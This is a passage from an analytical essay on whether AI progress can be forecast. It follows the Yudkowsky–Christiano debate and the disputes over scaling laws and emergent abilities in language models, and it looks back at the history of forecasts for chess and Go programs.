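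Predictions about abilities were far vaguer. Yudkowsky gives Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, credit for clearly predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3. Other readers thought the GPT-2 paper had predicted that bigger models would become more capable and more general. But when Gwern asked for a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 how large models would need to be to start learning from examples, Barnett replied that he had none. He added, fairly, that this was a much more specific question than whether models would reach GPT-3's score.

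The curve was a real regularity that people could have used, but many didn't. Gwern knew about the scaling papers, yet he thought the results of other large models showed that the curves were starting to bend, and that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. He admits this in an essay that celebrates scaling, which makes his recollection more credible, though he has kept editing the page for years. Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight therefore fails on the narrow question of the loss, because someone had drawn this line beforehand.

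### The reactions of May 2020

In the week of GPT-3's release, before the model had made its reputation, the well-informed pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote a post called "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". Nostalgebraist considered GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2", the next step in a series that had already gone from 1.5 billion parameters to 8, 11 and 17 billion, and thought GPT-2 had mattered more because it showed that size was important before everyone knew it.

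The commenter dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted about a model with 175 billion parameters, and suggested that without a clear answer the review was nothing but hindsight bias. nostalgebraist answered that he would have extended the existing trends, which had in fact continued. dxu thought this was too vague to count because nostalgebraist hadn't said how far the trends would go. The exchange took place soon after the result, but nobody can settle the matter without a record from before the paper.

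The predictions nostalgebraist made are more revealing because we can check them. He doubted that learning from a few examples in the prompt would ever be very useful in practice, and expected that people would always prefer fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of a particular task. Most people now use language models by typing a prompt, although the companies that make the models first fine-tune them to follow instructions. So although he found the curve unsurprising, he badly underestimated what it would lead to.

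nostalgebraist did notice one clue. The GPT-3 paper briefly described an experiment in which the model read the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and used the word correctly in a sentence. It succeeded six times out of six. He thought this result should have been the most prominent in the paper, and couldn't understand why the paper gave it so little space while testing about forty less interesting tasks in detail.

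Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalled that the consensus had been dismissive, and that within six months researchers "were scrambling to pontificate about how they had predicted it all along". Fischhoff's experiments give reason to expect this, but Gwern names no one who did it, and he had taken sides in the events he was recalling. His account of the consensus is also too simple. According to dxu, the most popular comment under nostalgebraist's post took the opposite view, that GPT-3 had confirmed an important prediction. Within days, nostalgebraist had already called the result an obvious extrapolation. People probably did revise their memories of GPT-3, but there is no good record of how many.

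### The gradualists' replies

Christiano answered Yudkowsky and Gwern mainly with forecasts. He guessed, for instance, that machine translation was then worth about $100 million a year, and that its value would roughly double each year rather than grow tenfold. He expected most of the growth, measured on a log scale, to come in years when the value less than tripled. He also argued that if the smooth measure is as hard to identify beforehand as Yudkowsky claimed, then most of the measures a gradualist names today should turn out to be jumpy.

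Yudkowsky objected that milestones are what matter, and that they are much harder to define in advance than to recognise afterwards. People want to know when humans will land on the moon, he said, and they can't work that out from a smooth trend in brain size over a million years. Barnett thought this amounted to a falsifiable prediction. He asked Yudkowsky to name a discontinuity that Yudkowsky expected and Christiano didn't, define it precisely, and propose a bet. Yudkowsky answered only that he was slightly hopeful about a separate exchange on automated theorem proving. In that exchange, he and Christiano found one milestone they disagreed about, an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

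Barnett also found it a bit suspicious that the things that supposedly jump are hard to measure, while everything that is measured changes smoothly. A vague impression of a leap can't be compared with a trend, and people who first met language models through GPT-3 may have seen a leap because they were unfamiliar with GPT-2. Another comment gave a counterexample to the idea that perplexity is unrelated to anything people care about. When Google tested its chatbot Meena, human ratings of whether its replies were sensible and specific rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell.

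Edouard Harris, another commenter, replied that some abilities that appear suddenly are measurable. GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic that smaller models couldn't, and anyone can count correct sums. He thought the underlying curve might well be smooth but steep. If accuracy rises from almost zero to almost perfect as models grow tenfold, and a company's next model is a hundred times bigger, nobody sees the intermediate results, so the public is surprised even though the measure is continuous.

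A user called Vaniver pointed out that forecasters can draw a horizontal line at the rating of the best humans on a chart of game-playing programs' ratings and see roughly when the programs will cross it. To forecast when language models would become a commercial product, they would have needed a similar line on the Penn Treebank chart, and nobody knew where to draw it. I find no good reply to this in the discussion.

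Harris went further and treated the lack of predictions as evidence. Knowing which abilities a bigger model would have is worth a lot of money, Harris argued, so the gradualists would have predicted them if they could. Barnett had argued, correctly, that a theory isn't refuted just because its supporters didn't make predictions. Harris's inference still has some force, but it assumes that people would have tried to make these predictions and then published them. Few people were studying the question before 2020, and a company that knew the answer would have had good reasons to keep it secret.

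### Predictable scores, unpredictable abilities

Much of the argument goes away if one accepts that the loss was predictable but its connection to useful abilities was not. nostalgebraist said something close to this in the comments on his post. The loss had improved smoothly up to 175 billion parameters, but scores on some individual tasks had flattened out, others were still rising, and others were too noisy to tell.

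*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) generalized the idea, describing large models as improving smoothly in overall performance with scale while specific abilities can appear abruptly. The smooth improvement makes it less risky to invest in a bigger model. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) compares the investment to "buying a mystery box", because the company can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can say little about what they will be or what precautions they will require. By 2024 this was something like an official view. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described overall improvement as predictable and specific abilities as hard to predict so far, although it noted that other measures might give earlier warning. It also cautioned that scaling laws are patterns in past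 data and are not guaranteed to hold.

People have tried to supply the missing connection. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, written after GPT-3, fits a trend between a model's loss and its accuracy on various benchmarks, then uses the scaling laws to estimate the loss of future models. This is the kind of written prediction that Gwern had asked for. But it depends on the trend between loss and accuracy holding for models much better than any used to fit it, which is what is in dispute.

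*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) reports more success. Its method condenses models' scores on standard benchmarks into a few general measures of ability, then uses these to predict results on harder tasks. Using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, it accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. Programming ability was especially informative. This is good evidence that the connection is less mysterious than it looked in 2020. But GPT-4 was already a year old, so the result is a backtest by people who could have known the answer. The method can also only predict scores on tests that exist, so it would not have led anyone in 2019 to test models on made-up words such as "farduddle".

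### What would change their minds

The claim about hindsight is the easiest to test. If it is right, measures that people name beforehand should give rougher lines than measures they pick for retrospective charts. If the lines are about equally smooth, choosing afterwards explains little of the smoothness. Rob Bensinger, who defended Yudkowsky in the comments, accepted a similar test. He said it would change his mind considerably if someone predicted progress in machine learning very well for several years, "with foresight rather than hindsight".

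Evidence against Christiano's view would include the measures he named repeatedly breaking from their trends. He also said it would seem crazy to him if a company spent $1 billion developing a technology and then earned $100 billion a year from it. The middle position would be weakened if forecasters repeatedly and correctly predicted which abilities the next model would have, and at what size, before anyone trained it. A sudden bend in the loss curve would also weaken it, since under that position loss is predictable and abilities are not.

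Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden transformation is much harder to test. He says he expects business as usual until the world starts to end, and that until then he too would often extend straight trend lines. Ten more years of steady progress would therefore count only slightly against him. Christiano accepted that they might agree about the near future, but said that if so, Yudkowsky shouldn't come back in five years and claim that the world had looked as he predicted.

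Christiano wanted bets partly because, he said, betting beforehand could correct for his hindsight bias. He constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and more that looked like evidence against it. Bets would settle the disagreement slowly, though. Suppose Christiano gives each of eight independent surprises a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, the odds shift towards Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If exactly one happens, they shift towards Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. In late 2021 they had far fewer than eight such questions, and Yudkowsky called what they had "pretty bare".

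## Choosing the measure after the results are in

Someone who searches through fifty measures for a straight line will probably find one by luck, and even 20 may be enough. Suppose none of the 20 follows a real trend, but each has an independent 10% chance of looking straight. The chance that at least one looks straight is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The search also removes most of the chart's value as evidence. Suppose each measure would look straight 80% of the time if progress were regular and 10% of the time by luck if it were not. When someone names a measure beforehand and it turns out straight, that result is eight times as likely under regular progress as under luck. When someone picks the straightest of 20 measures afterwards, the ratio falls to about 1.1, because the search would nearly always find a straight line if progress were regular and would still find one 88% of the time if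 it were not.

Real measures are correlated, which makes finding a straight line by chance less likely. Researchers who reduce the errors on one image test usually reduce them on others too, so 20 measures may amount to four measures and their near copies. If the copies always agree, the searcher has only four chances, and the probability of finding a straight line by chance drops to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If all 20 move together, it is 10%, the same as for a single measure. But correlation also weakens a common defence of smooth charts, that a field has many of them, because ten straight lines that are copies of one another are a single piece of evidence.

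A chart-maker doesn't even need a second test to have a choice, because the same results can go on different scales.

### AlexNet on three scales

In an annual contest called ImageNet, which began in 2010, researchers wrote programs to label photographs. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and the judges counted an error (a "top-5 error") if none of them was right. In 2010 and 2011 every team got at least 25% of the pictures wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet got 16.4% wrong, while every other team still got at least 25% wrong. Many people date the modern era of AI from this result.

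AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) put the jump at 3, 4 or 6 years of progress, depending on the scale. All three figures follow from the winners' error rates, which were 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Each figure is the progress made between 2011 and 2012 divided by the progress made the year before, minus the one year of progress that was expected anyway.

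| Scale | 2010 to 2011 | 2011 to 2012 | Ratio | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error rate (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Reciprocal (1 / error rate) | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

AI Impacts considers the plain error rate the least plausible scale, since cutting errors from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. But the contest had only two earlier results in 2012, and two points fit a straight line on any scale, so nobody could have told from the contest data which of the three trends AlexNet had broken.

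The jump is below the project's ten-year threshold on all three scales, but the earlier rate of progress is based on a single year. If the 2011 winner had got 27% of the pictures wrong instead of 25.8%, the jump on the logarithmic scale would have been more than ten years.

Later results make AlexNet look slightly behind schedule. The winning error rates were 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015. A least-squares line through the logarithms of all six winning rates gives 15.1% for 2012, little more than one point below AlexNet's 16.4%. Someone who extended the same kind of line at the end of 2011 would have predicted 23.6%, about seven points too high. A reader who saw only the finished chart would not guess that anything unusual had happened in 2012.

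Neural networks had won image contests before AlexNet. Dan Cireșan and colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, had been training similar networks on graphics chips, which was about 60 times faster than using an ordinary processor. Their networks won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, and one did better than people at recognising traffic signs. AlexNet's makers called the earlier design "somewhat similar".

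These results don't change the figures of 3, 4 and 6 years, because none of the four contests was ImageNet, but they do make AlexNet more foreseeable. Someone who followed the smaller contests in 2011 had good reason to expect such a network to do well on ImageNet, although they would have had to guess that success with traffic signs would carry over to a thousand categories of photograph. As with aeroplanes and the transatlantic speed record, the method had been improving for a while before it affected the measure people later plotted. However, Cireșan's results are much easier to pick out as important now that we know what came next. To show that people should have expected AlexNet, one would have to list every method that won an image contest in 2011 and count how many went on to similar success.

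### Sudden abilities and scoring rules

The choice of measure can also make steady progress look sudden. This became the main issue in a dispute about language models after Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

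"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" took many of its examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example in its prompt. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters.

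Wei and colleagues saw that scoring might partly explain the jumps. If a long answer counts only when every character is right, a model can improve a great deal before its score moves. They checked six of the BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already falling while the scores stayed near chance. But the falling loss did not show when the scores would rise sharply, and some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

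In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used a calculation to show how this could happen. If a model has to produce a five-digit sum and gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole sum right with probability p⁵ and gets an average of 5 × (1 − p) digits wrong.

| Chance of each digit being right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of the whole sum being right |
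|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The middle column falls in equal steps, while the last column gains 5 points in the first step and 26 in the final one. Short tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 3% chance of getting each sum right has about a 40% chance of scoring zero on a test of 30 sums, and anyone who saw that score would conclude that the model couldn't add.

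When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of corrections each answer needed, the jump turned into a gradual improvement. They also gave the models many more sums, and found that even the smallest did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing rule. Edouard Harris had guessed something close to this, a smooth but steep curve. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under two scoring rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. The researchers also created a jump in an image network whose accuracy rose smoothly with size, by giving it credit only when it labelled several pictures in a row correctly.

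Yudkowsky could reply that this is just what he complains about, since someone saw a jump and then found a graph without one. That objection has some force against the rescoring but much less against the larger tests, because nobody had yet measured whether the small models would score a little above zero, as the calculation predicted.

The paper also warns that BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family that some would show a jump by chance, as in the calculation with 20 measures. It puts the number at about a million, although its own figures (220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 families) multiply to 88,000. That is still more than enough for a person to find smooth charts or jumpy ones, whichever they prefer.

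Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that abilities never appear suddenly, and they accepted that the best measure depends on what people want. For example, someone who needs correct sums has little use for a model that gets only four of five digits right.

### Jumps that survived a change of scoring

Some later studies found abrupt changes even on continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text and compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two broad exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

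For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold remained. A second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), also improved faster below the threshold, but it had been improving above it too. They argue that those earlier gains need not reflect any skill at the task, which may be right but leaves some doubt about the threshold. Once scores began to rise, they climbed gradually rather than jumping, but a forecaster who extended the flat part would still have been wrong. The threshold of 2.2 is the sort of horizontal line that Vaniver said was missing from the Penn Treebank chart, but it applies only to models trained on the same text, and the researchers found it by looking at the results.

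*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to how Schaeffer and colleagues detected jumps across BIG-Bench. They used a score that divides the total improvement by the median step between models of increasing size. If four models get 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the total improvement is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the score is 8.5. That is below their threshold for a jump, though most people would call a rise from 20% to 90% sudden. The survey also reports that some tasks, such as modular arithmetic, still show jumps after a change of measure.

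Chance during training may explain some of the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. On an addition task, the models fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit or symbol in the answer. A chart usually has only one model at each size, so if two neighbouring models happen to come from different clusters, it shows a jump that a second training run might have moved or removed.

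Scoring rules therefore account for many of the jumps reported in 2022, but probably not all. The remaining scores are also hard to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Results on the rest were noisy, had no trend, got worse, changed direction or rose suddenly. The shape of the results could depend on details that few readers of a chart would notice. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models followed a clean trend while another's rose and fell, although the groups had used some of the same training text. The paper drew on only two projects, so 39% is not an estimate for tests in general. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly concludes that a good choice of measure helps but extrapolating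 to particular tasks remains difficult.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a promising way around the flat part of the curve. They make a test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model the first tenth of a worked solution, then the first two tenths. Small models that score almost nothing on the original test score something on the easier versions, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints grow. The researchers fit one formula to model size and amount of help together, then set the help to zero to predict how a larger model will do unaided.

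In their best-known case, the hints came from a stronger model that could see the solution, and they influenced each word of the answer. The formula predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to within 3 percentage points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. An ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

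This backtest was not quite blind. The researchers kept the large models out of the fit, but they had already seen those models' results when they chose the shape of the curve. They also needed a test with known solutions.

### Smooth averages of uneven tasks

In May 2022, before most of this work, Alyssa Vance tried to extrapolate progress on individual tasks from published results for three families of models. In her LessWrong post, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), she found that the tasks that improved most from one model size to the next did not also improve most at the following step. For PaLM, gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters accounted for only 4% of the variation in gains from 62 to 540 billion. For DeepMind's Gopher, the correlation was about zero on both BIG-Bench and MMLU.

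Several readers blamed noise, since some of the tasks have only about a hundred questions. Vance pointed out that noise should make the correlation negative, because both gains involve the middle model. If that model does too well on a task by luck, the first gain looks too big and the second too small. Suppose that a task's true gain is the same in both steps but varies between tasks with variance V, and that each score has a random error with variance s². The correlation between the two gains is then (V − s²) / (V + 2s²), which ranges from −0.5 with only noise to 1 with no noise. It is zero only when V equals s², and Vance doubted that the two would balance every time.

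Other readers explained the result by suggesting that each task follows its own S-curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The second Gopher comparison ran from 7 billion parameters to 280 billion, a factor of 40. If the steep part usually spans less than that, most of a task's improvement happens in a single step, and its gain in one step is little help in predicting its gain in the next. Vance replied that if tasks were levelling off near 100%, the result should have changed when she replotted the scores on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, but it had not. Gwern objected that she was treating 62 tasks as 62 pieces of evidence about scaling when she had compared only one set of models, and that two models are too few to show a curve.

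An average can be smooth even if every task in it jumps. If 100 tasks each go from 0% to 100% at some model size, and those sizes are scattered at random over five tenfold increases in scale, then each tenfold increase adds about 20 points to the average, give or take 4. With only four tasks, it would add 20 points, give or take 20, which would not look like a trend. The average is smooth only if the tasks jump at different sizes. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the average of the four tests that began to improve at the same loss would also bend at that loss.

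*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, confirmed the pattern with far more data, 36 model sizes from 11 designs. Epoch AI fitted curves to the weaker models and used them to predict the stronger ones. For the average score on a whole benchmark, predictions one tenfold increase ahead missed by 6 percentage points. Over half of the individual tasks were predictable to within 10%, but predictions for some were much worse. Epoch AI also thought that earlier analyses had found no predictability because they had examined so few models. Vance's result was therefore partly a consequence of sparse data, but she was right to worry about single tasks, because averages don't show when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill.

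### Researchers who stop at the record

Progress can also look smooth because of when researchers choose to publish. In a LessWrong post called *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt noticed that the ImageNet record had improved quite steadily for years, though only a few ideas had made a real difference. He suggested that researchers with a good new idea work on it until they beat the record and then publish, without finding out how much further the idea could go.

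Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. It was a large advance, and he thinks that removing it would greatly harm later models. But the paper that introduced it lowered the best top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt mentions ResNet, the design that won the 2015 ImageNet contest, as a likely exception, because it beat the record by a wide margin.

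The argument is plausible, but one small improvement doesn't show why the researchers stopped there. The batch normalisation paper was mainly about speed, and reported that the method let a network reach the same accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps. A chart of training steps would therefore have shown a large improvement. There may also have been little room left to improve accuracy on ImageNet, since some of its labels are wrong.

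The 4.82% figure was public when the paper came out in 2015. A forecaster who had noticed that new records usually beat old ones by a little could have used that pattern immediately, whatever caused it. But the pattern depends on researchers behaving the same way, and Greenblatt concluded that smooth benchmarks are a poor guide to a future in which the incentives may be very different. One reader replied that many people will still be working hard for tiny improvements just before AI matches human abilities, so the incentives might not change much.

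### Which of these effects are hindsight

Choosing a test or a scale because the later results fall on a straight line is a hindsight effect, since nobody could have made that choice at the time. Picking the one measure out of 20 that happens to fit is an example, and so is drawing the line that makes AlexNet look late. Whether a scoring rule involves hindsight depends on who chose it and when. People were already scoring only exact answers as correct when GPT-3's arithmetic seemed to jump, so the jump was a real surprise to anyone forecasting that score. The partial-credit scores that removed the jump came afterwards. Choosing a partial-credit score now for next year's models does not involve hindsight.

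Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight doesn't apply to averaging across tasks, as long as the list of tasks was fixed before the results. It also doesn't apply to the habit of publishing just past the record, because that habit shaped the charts people saw at the time. But both practices support Christiano less than they seem to, because they would produce smooth charts even if the underlying abilities and ideas arrived in jumps.

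## Chess and Go: the curves today and the forecasts of the time

Chess is probably the best case for the view that AI progress was regular all along. Programs have competed for decades, people published forecasts from the start, and players already had a measure of strength. The physicist Arpad Elo designed his rating system for human players, and the United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. Only differences between Elo ratings matter. If one player is rated d points above another, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 gives 76% and 400 gives 91%. Players gain rating points when they score more than expected and lose them when they score less.

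### The chess line and the machine it leaves out

The usual chart of computer chess progress comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating rose roughly in a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, put the slope at about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. At that rate, each year's best program would score about 57% on average against the previous year's best.

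Part of the 2008 jump came from new computers. The association switched to machines with faster processors and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. A new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead on the same list. Ratings also jumped on two other lists that had not changed their hardware, so the program was a real advance. The jump equalled four years of progress, or about 200 points at 50 points a year. Without the new hardware, it would have been about 80 points, or less than two years of progress.

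In 2013 the chart of chess ratings looked much less regular than it does now. Grace, using archived copies of the Swedish list, saw a single jump at the end of 2008 and no progress afterwards. She described chess progress as smooth since the 1960s except for the previous five years. But the top rating rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 by July 2020, an average gain of 47 points a year. The stall is easy to miss on a chart drawn today, but a forecaster who expected it to continue would have predicted ratings that were too low.

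The Swedish list also leaves out Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. The list covers only standard hardware, and Deep Blue ran on hundreds of purpose-built chess chips. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program on the list did not overtake the best human rating until 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had 2,902 points and Kasparov's record was 2,851. If we count back from 2006 at 50 points a year, the best ordinary program was at about 2,450 in 1997. Nobody knows how strong Deep Blue was, and it won the match by only 3½ to 2½. If it played at around 2,800, it was seven years ahead of the trend for ordinary programs. The chart is smooth partly because it omits Deep Blue, whose win is the result most people remember.

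Charts that start before the 1980s rely on ratings reconstructed later. Luke Muehlhauser compiled one in 2011 from a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, a computer museum's report and Wikipedia. In a note that Grace quotes, he said that he excluded everything before 1965 and after 2008, and that he removed a few other entries, which were not outliers, "to avoid clutter". Moravec's own chart gives about 800 points to a program from 1957, before the federation had adopted Elo ratings. Another chart, by L. Stephen Coles, puts a machine above 1,000 in about 1950, seven years before the first complete chess program. AI Impacts could not find the sources for either figure.

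### Chess forecasts from 1958 to 1990

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. They were 29 years too early. They were overconfident, but they did not ignore a trend, because there was only one complete chess program in 1958 and it had no rating. Their forecast looks careless on today's chart because a line that starts at 800 rating points in 1957 and rises by 50 a year reaches Kasparov's 2,851 in 1998.

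In 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. The best program of the time, MacHack, had a tournament rating of roughly 1,500, and Levy's was about 2,300. For McCarthy and Michie to win, programs had to improve by about 80 points a year. Coles later calculated that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960, which would have put them level with Levy in about 1988. Nobody could have calculated this rate in 1968, again because too few programs had ratings. Levy won his bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, and lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in 1989.

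By 1980 the best chess programs had ratings of about 2,000 points, 500 more than MacHack 13 years earlier, a gain of a little under 40 points a year. Researchers also partly understood why ratings were rising. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper added about 200 points. By one later estimate, searching an extra level requires a computer about six times as fast. If computers double in speed every two years, they become six times faster in a little over five, which also gives about 39 points a year. The world champion in 1980, Anatoly Karpov, had a rating of about 2,700. At 40 points a year, programs would reach that rating in 1997 or 1998.

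That forecast was more accurate than its reasoning justified. Thompson had found that the gain from each level shrank above 2,000 points, the range the forecast covers. Better software made up the difference, and Grace roughly estimates that hardware caused only about half of the long-run improvement. Kasparov then raised the target by more than 100 points, but Deep Blue was well ahead of ordinary programs. These errors happened to cancel. Still, someone who extended the line in 1980 without considering any of this would have made a very good forecast.

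Around 1990, extending the rating trend also gave better forecasts than prominent experts did, whether they were too pessimistic or too optimistic. Early in 1988 Kasparov said that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat one, Bent Larsen, that November. In 1990 Deep Thought's makers wrote that its successor might beat Kasparov as early as 1992, which was five years too early. Deep Thought was then about 250 points behind him. Closing that gap at 50 points a year would take until 1995, which was two years too early. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who openly extrapolated from the ratings, predicted in a 1990 book that computers would beat the best human players before the end of the decade. So computer chess ratings did follow a regular trend, though only from about 1980, and experts failed to use it.

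### Go before AlphaGo

Amateur Go players start at about 30 kyu and work up to 1 kyu, then to 1 dan and beyond. Professionals have their own scale from 1 to 9 dan. In a game between amateurs, the weaker player usually gets a handicap of one free stone for each rank of difference, so the number of stones a program needs is a measure of its strength.

Grace estimated that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Programs seldom entered rated tournaments, so the figures for the 1980s are guesses by the programmer David Fotland and the editors of a Go wiki. Prize matches against young trainee professionals give firmer evidence, but they show uneven progress. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change over another three-year period.

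Go programs became much stronger after 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many semi-random games from it. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives the ranks of one such program, Zen, on the online server KGS. Zen was 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. A least-squares line through these four points rises by 1.3 ranks a year and reaches 9 dan, close to professional strength, at about the end of 2014.

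At least one person published a forecast of this kind. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an early 2016 essay by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, reports that Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years. DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional in 2015, and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) prefers to date superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Yamashita was therefore off by zero to two years, depending on what counts as superhuman.

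Go players' own guesses were mixed. In the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 19 of 30 people expected a program to hold 6 dan within a year. *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, a thread from March 2012, suggests they were about right. Longer-range forecasts were more cautious. In June 2011 one poster guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. In March 2012 Ingo Althofer asked in the forum thread *Provocative Question* how soon programs would overtake professionals, and one reply put the first win without a handicap about ten years away.

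Althofer recalled that several programmers had expected Monte Carlo methods to reach a limit soon, and that he had believed them until Zen's latest wins. Another poster argued that real professional strength would need a new approach, because programs still had no good way to evaluate a position. He was right. Progress slowed after 2012, and AlphaGo solved the problem with a neural network that evaluated positions.

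A bet on Go went much like Levy's. The computer scientist John Tromp bet $1,000 that no program would beat him by the end of 2010. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* recounts that he won the match for the bet 4–0, then lost a second match, against Zen, 3–1 in January 2012. Tromp had stayed ahead of programs for one year after his deadline, compared with 11 years for Levy.

The slowdown makes Yamashita's forecast less impressive. In 2014 and 2015 the leading programs still usually needed a four-stone handicap against top professionals, as they had in 2012. Brundage admits that if Yamashita had redone his calculation a year before AlphaGo, he would probably have predicted a later date. Yamashita's original date was good even though the programs he extrapolated from had fallen well below his trend line by then.

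In May 2014, Alan Levinovitz reported in *Wired* that he had asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, had made a similar forecast in 2007. His ten years would end in 2017, only three years after Coulom spoke, and his forecast turned out to be about right.

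### The announcement and the missing rivals

On 27 January 2016 Google's DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap the previous October. In its *Nature* paper, DeepMind described this as a feat that people had thought was at least a decade away. The same day, Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, and credited the observation to the paper. But the paper's claim was about people's expectations, and only a few years earlier the trend itself had pointed to about 2015. Yudkowsky took the result as evidence that new algorithms can break smooth trends. Christiano later also put the jump at about ten years.

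Most experts may not have expected to wait ten years. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey on the question. He reports that Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told him in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. He also says that he and others had disputed Coulom's pessimism on Twitter before the announcement. He published these recollections after the result. The statement in CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* that such progress "wasn't expected for another ten years or so" also came afterwards, in March 2016. Coulom's answer is better evidence because *Wired* printed it beforehand.

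Brundage then examined DeepMind's chart, which showed AlphaGo far above earlier programs but left out two recent rivals. Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen, had briefly reached about 7 dan on KGS in January 2016, reportedly by adding neural networks. Facebook's darkfmcts3 had reached a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. DeepMind had probably drawn the chart before these results. Brundage thought adding them would slightly reduce the gap but not close it.

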